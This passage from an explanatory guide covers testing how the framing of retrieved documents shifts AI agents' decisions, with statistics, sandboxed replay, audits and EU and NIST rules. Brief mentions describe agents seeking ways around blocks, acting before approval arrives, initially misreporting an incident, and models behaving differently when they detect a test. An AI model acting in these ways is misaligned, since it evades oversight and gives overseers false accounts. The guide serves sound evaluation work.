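One solution is to give each case a single score. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, a medical study with several answers from each family, used a version of McNemar's test that Durkalski and colleagues had developed for this situation. If d is the average shift within one case, the statistic is

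(sum of d)² / (sum of d²)

and the tester compares it with 3.84 as before. With one pair per case, every d is 1, 0 or −1, and the formula becomes the ordinary McNemar statistic.

Another option is to resample whole cases. A computer draws cases at random, with replacement, keeps all the results for each chosen case together, and recalculates the net shift. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated shifts form the interval. Zhang and colleagues did this with their 240 scenarios, keeping all seven models' answers at every probability level together for each scenario.

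The tester has to decide what counts as a case. If the shop wants to know about refund requests in general, it can resample requests. If it wants to know whether the result would hold under other policies, the policies are the independent units, and the shop may have very few. Yao and colleagues tested requests under nine public policies, and one of their checks randomly reversed the effect's direction for whole policies. With nine policies, the smallest possible p-value from this check is 0.004. With five, it is 0.0625, so even an effect in the same direction under every policy could not reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

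### When the tester makes many comparisons

A thorough test might cover several types of framing, several models and several kinds of request. If a tester makes 20 independent comparisons and wording has no effect in any of them, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level.

Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive across a set of comparisons at 5% or below. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With four comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05 / 4, the next below 0.05 / 3, and so on. At the first failure, the tester stops and treats that result and all the remaining ones as not significant. If the p-values are 0.001, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.2, the first two pass. The third is above its threshold of 0.025, although it would have counted as significant if it were the only comparison.

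The correction has to include every comparison the tester made, not just the ones reported. The software library *evalci* (2026), for example, runs all the pairwise comparisons between models and adjusts them together.

A shop that wants to say its agent is robust to all ten types of framing needs the agent to pass all ten equivalence tests. This requirement makes a false claim less likely, so the tests need no further correction for multiple testing, but it also makes a true claim much harder to establish. If each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, an agent with no framing effect would pass all ten only 11% of the time. To raise that to 80%, each test would need about 98% power, which requires about 1,260 pairs instead of 685.

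## Testing the whole agent before and after release

A paired test shows how a model responds to a note it reads. In live use, other software determines whether the model sees the note, what else it sees and what happens to its decision. The effect on customers can therefore be smaller or larger than the effect on the model.

Suppose unfavourable wording lowers approvals by 12 percentage points when the model reads the note and can't look anything up. If the live search returns the note for 60% of requests, and a photograph settles a third of those cases regardless of the note's wording, the wording lowers approvals across all requests by about 12 × 0.6 × ⅔ = 4.8 points.

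Other parts of the system could increase the shift. A search might return three sceptical notes instead of one, or a summary might turn "claims there is a fault" into "the fault is unconfirmed". If the agent saves "possible false claim" to its memory, those words could count against the same customer months later. Instructions can increase or reduce the shift, as they did when shopping agents were told whether their user trusted experts.

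Changes in wording can also cause errors in agents that cope well with other problems. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), sent to the US standards agency NIST by the team behind *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), describes more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. The agents often handled technical faults such as timeouts well, but a reworded request with the same meaning could make them fail or act differently. The team reworded requests, not documents, so the results don't measure the framing effect in a retrieved file.

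### Swapping documents in a copy of the system

ABxLab, the software that Cherep and colleagues used to test shopping agents, shows how to change a document without rebuilding the system around it. It applies an editing function I to each page on its way to the agent, which sees

õ = I(o)

where o is the original page. The website itself doesn't change. The agent can still click, scroll, type and switch tabs, and it sees only the part of the page on its screen. Its earlier thoughts and notes stay in its context, so an inserted sentence can influence it several steps later.

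A shop could put similar software between its refund agent and the agent's tools:

1. Copy the live system, including its instructions, search index and memory, and restore the same copy before every run.
2. Replace the payment and email tools with stand-ins that record each request and send back the usual reply, so that no money moves.
3. When the database returns the note under test, replace its text with one of the paired versions. Let everything else through unchanged.
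4. Let the agent work until it pays, refuses, passes the case to a person or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

The software has to replace the note everywhere it appears. If a search preview or an old summary still has the original wording, the agent will see both versions.

This method misses any effect that wording has on which documents a search finds. To include that effect, the tester can store the two versions in separate copies of the database and rebuild the search index for each. If the shift is larger with this setup, the search is adding to it.

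Testing an agent's memory takes a longer test, with two requests from the same customer. The first request comes with a slanted note and the second with a neutral file. If the second decision depends on how the first note was worded, the agent's memory has retained the note's tone.

### What to record

The final action shows whether wording mattered, but not how. The tester should also keep a record of how the agent got there.

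| Record | What it might reveal |
|---|---|
| Documents opened, with their text as the agent saw it | Sceptical wording led the agent to skip the photograph |
| Tools called, including failed calls | The agent looked for a way around a block |
| Final action | The agent refused the refund instead of passing the case to a person |
| Whether it asked for approval, and waited | The agent asked and went ahead in the same turn, as in the Cincinnati incident |
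| Cost of any error, and whether anyone can undo it | A late refund costs little, but a wrong dose may do lasting harm |

The tester should compare whole runs instead of matching them step by step, because two runs can diverge quickly. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed the action that a web agent had chosen first, then ran it again. At the next step, the agent chose the same action as in the original run only 28% of the time, and the wording of the pages reached in the two runs had a similarity of 0.52, where 1 means identical. Some divergence was inevitable because the researchers had forced a different first action, but the result shows why the fifth step, for example, may be quite different in two runs of the same case.

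Full records also reveal errors that a success rate doesn't show. The Princeton University team had a language model check each run on a customer service benchmark against rules set in advance. The most common violation across all the models was an incorrect charge or refund. A shop whose agent handles refunds could use a similar checker, but should give it the facts of the case in neutral wording, since a slanted note might influence the checker too.

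The record should come from the software's logs, because an agent's own account can change with the question. Cuadros and Maiga describe how the agent in the Cincinnati incident first reported a technical failure, then in a later structured interview described something much closer to a breach of policy. They also recommend comparing the system's files and registers before and after an incident. The lab's first review missed the 107 components because it covered only installed packages.

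The tester needs to know the right decision to estimate the cost of an error. Two members of staff can decide each case from the policy and a plain list of facts before anyone runs the agent. They need to be careful, because the Princeton team found that mistakes in a benchmark's answer key had made agents look overconfident when the agents were right.

### Which decisions to test first

An organisation with several agents can't test everything at once. A rough estimate of how many decisions wording changes is

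decisions × share with slanted documents × share of close cases × shift in close cases

The table applies this to three agents over a month. The figures are invented except for the 2.5%, which matches the rate of stigmatising terms in the hospital admission notes described earlier.

| | Refund desk | Clinical assistant | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the documents | Support staff, with little to gain | Clinicians, for each other | Sellers, who profit from the choice |
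| Decisions | 10,000 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Share with slanted documents | 7.5% | 2.5% | 100% |
| Share of close cases | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Shift in close cases | 30 points | 20 points | 25 points |
| Decisions changed | About 23 | 2 | 50 |
| Harm from a wrong decision | A customer loses $40, which the shop can repay | Untreated pain, or too much of a strong drug | The firm overspends by $200 |

The organisation should test the clinical assistant first, even though it changes the fewest decisions. The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most failures by AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Averaging the harm over all decisions would hide the two patients' cases.

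The purchasing agent's errors cost about $10,000 a month, compared with $900 for the refund desk, and sellers have a reason to learn which wording influences its choices. Its test documents should therefore include typical product pages and the most persuasive honest copy the tester can write.

The refund desk could move up the list if staff write sceptical notes mainly about one group of customers. Each customer would lose only $40, but the shop would be treating that group unfairly. An agent that acts alone should also come before one whose work a person checks.

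### Setting a tolerance

The tolerance, written down before the test, becomes the margin of the equivalence test. If the shop will accept at most 100 changed decisions in 10,000, the margin is one percentage point. Showing that the shift is within that margin would take about 17,000 pairs if decisions disagree in 20% of them, by the equivalence formula in the previous section.

Few shops could write and check that many pairs. A shop could more realistically set the margin at 5 points, which takes 685 pairs, and have a person review refusals in close cases. It would still need a separate limit on flips.

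Some actions should never happen, such as a large payment without approval. If the agent makes no such payment in n independent runs, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. After 300 runs without one, the rate could still be about 1%, or 100 payments in 10,000 requests. Testing alone can't rule out rare failures, so the payment software should block large payments that lack approval.

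The plan should also state what happens if the agent fails the test. The shop could change the system and test it again, limit the agent to clear-cut requests, or cancel the release. A team that waits until after the test to decide may be tempted to relax the tolerance to meet a launch date.

### When to test again

The shop should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, instructions, search software or reasoning setting. Even a small change can alter the agent's choices, as with the update that reversed Gemini's preferred row in the mock shop.

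More capable models need testing too. The Princeton University team compared models released between early 2024 and late 2025 and found that accuracy had risen steadily but overall reliability had improved only slightly. The team's measure of reliability combined consistency, robustness and the ability to predict failure.

New documents can also affect the agent's decisions. If the shop buys another retailer and imports its support notes, the agent will read notes written in a different style. A new form that makes staff choose between "fault confirmed" and "fault not confirmed" could change the notes just as much.

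Some changes happen without the shop's knowledge, for example when a supplier updates a model but keeps its name. A short weekly test can help catch these changes, but only if they cause large shifts. If flips are as common as in the earlier worked example, 50 pairs would reliably detect a shift of about 20 points. Combining four weeks of results, with different cases each week, would lower this to about 10 points.

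Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) list the best frequency for such checks as an open question in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers. They also found that organisations struggle to keep up with rapid releases from suppliers.

### Auditing live decisions

A test before release uses cases that somebody chose. An audit starts with decisions the agent has really made:

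1. Draw a random sample of recent decisions, including refusals.
2. Restore each file as it stood when the agent read it.
3. Write a neutral version of the slanted document, and have someone check that the facts match.
4. Run the agent on both the original and the neutral version, with the payment tool disconnected.

The rerun of the original shows how many decisions would have changed anyway.

Suppose the shop samples 300 refusals. The agent approves 51 of them (17%) when it reads a neutral wording, and 24 (8%) when it reads the original again. Wording therefore accounts for about 9 of the 17 percentage points. If the agent refuses 2,000 requests a month, that is about 180 customers a month.

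A person should then review the cases where the decision changed. In some, the customer will deserve a refund. In others, the original refusal may have been right, because the rewrite removed a doubt that the support worker had good reason to express.

The audit depends on logs that include the text the agent read. The shop should save that text itself, because a link to the customer's file would show only the current version. But saved files contain personal information, and Rao and colleagues list privacy as a barrier to monitoring. A hospital would have to restrict who can read its sample and probably run the audit on its own systems.

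### What the law and standards require

The EU's AI Act requires some organisations to run tests of this general kind. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" ones, which include those used for hiring or credit scoring and some systems in regulated products. An agent that handles refunds or purchasing probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but a clinical assistant could if it sorts emergency patients by urgency or qualifies as a medical device.

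According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the EU has postponed these rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the law, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

*Article 9* of the EU AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" and to review their risks regularly afterwards. A limit on how much framing may change an agent's decisions would fit this requirement well, although the article doesn't mention wording. The current text is on the European Commission's website.

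*Article 15* requires these systems to perform consistently and to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies", including those that arise from dealing with people. It covers attacks in a separate paragraph. A note that uses the word "claims" could count as an inconsistency if two workers describe the same event differently, although a lawyer could argue otherwise. It is neither an error nor an attack. The general duty to perform consistently looks like a firmer basis for requiring a test. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the article's robustness provisions.

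Article 15 also covers feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after release, where a system's biased output affects its later input. An agent that retrieves its own past refusals could create such a loop even if its model never changes, and it is unclear whether Article 15 covers that case.

Testing and design are mainly the job of the provider, the organisation that develops the system or sells it under its own name. *Article 26* gives the deployer, the organisation that uses it, a different set of duties:

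- follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and report it and stop using it if it may present a serious risk;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise.

An organisation can be both a provider and a deployer. Under the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated edition of *Article 26*, anyone who has a system developed and puts it into service under their own name is a provider. A hospital that builds a high-risk assistant on a rented model may therefore have to do the provider's tests itself.

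Technical standards should eventually give more detail. Under the Act, a system built to an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. As of October 2026, the only such standard available covered quality management, and Europe's standards bodies were still working on the rest. They had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

US guidance from NIST is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced AI 800-2, a draft guide to testing language models and agents, with comments open until 31 March 2026. The draft adapts its definition of robustness from an international standard: maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances". The Princeton team urged NIST to add repeated runs, reworded requests and altered data formats. Those additions would help, but an agent could pass all of these tests and still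 be influenced by the tone of a support note.

A July 2026 best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover agent evaluations and refers readers to other work, including the NIST draft. Rao and colleagues also found no trusted standard for monitoring systems after release.

### What developers publish

An organisation may not find a developer's own figures for framing effects. Cuadros and Maiga cite a 2025 index of 30 commercial agents, 25 of which had no published account of their safety. Allouah and colleagues propose public dashboards that would show how each release of a shopping model responds to position, price, ratings and badges.

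Such figures would help a buyer choose between models and notice when an update changes a model's behavior. But they would come from tests in someone else's setup, so the buyer would also need to run its own tests.

### What these tests can miss

Rao and colleagues report that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use. Invented names, round prices and a payment tool that always answers instantly could reveal the test. A model that picks up on these clues may examine the evidence more carefully, and the tester would then measure a smaller framing effect than customers experience.

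Replaying real cases reduces this risk. The tester can also mix test files with real ones and ask the model to pick out the tests. If it succeeds, the test files need to look more like the real ones. Failure is only mildly reassuring, because a model may react to signs that it doesn't identify when asked.

Invented documents can also differ from real ones in ways that change the result. Real support notes contain abbreviations, typing errors and half-finished sentences. A sceptical verb may influence the agent less in a short, untidy note than in a carefully matched pair of invented notes, or more if the untidy note contains little else.

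ABxLab has a similar limitation. Cherep and colleagues removed products whose titles contained phrases such as "top-rated" to make their inserted sentence easier to study. On a real page full of such phrases, one more might have less effect. The researchers also caution against applying the exact figures to richer settings.

Tone and evidence also tend to occur together in real files. For example, support workers may write "claims" mostly when a photograph is missing. A paired test separates the two, which is the right way to find out whether the word alone has an effect. But sceptical notes may rarely come with strong evidence in practice, so the test could give a poor estimate of how many real decisions the word changes. The live audit gives a better estimate because it keeps each note with its original evidence.
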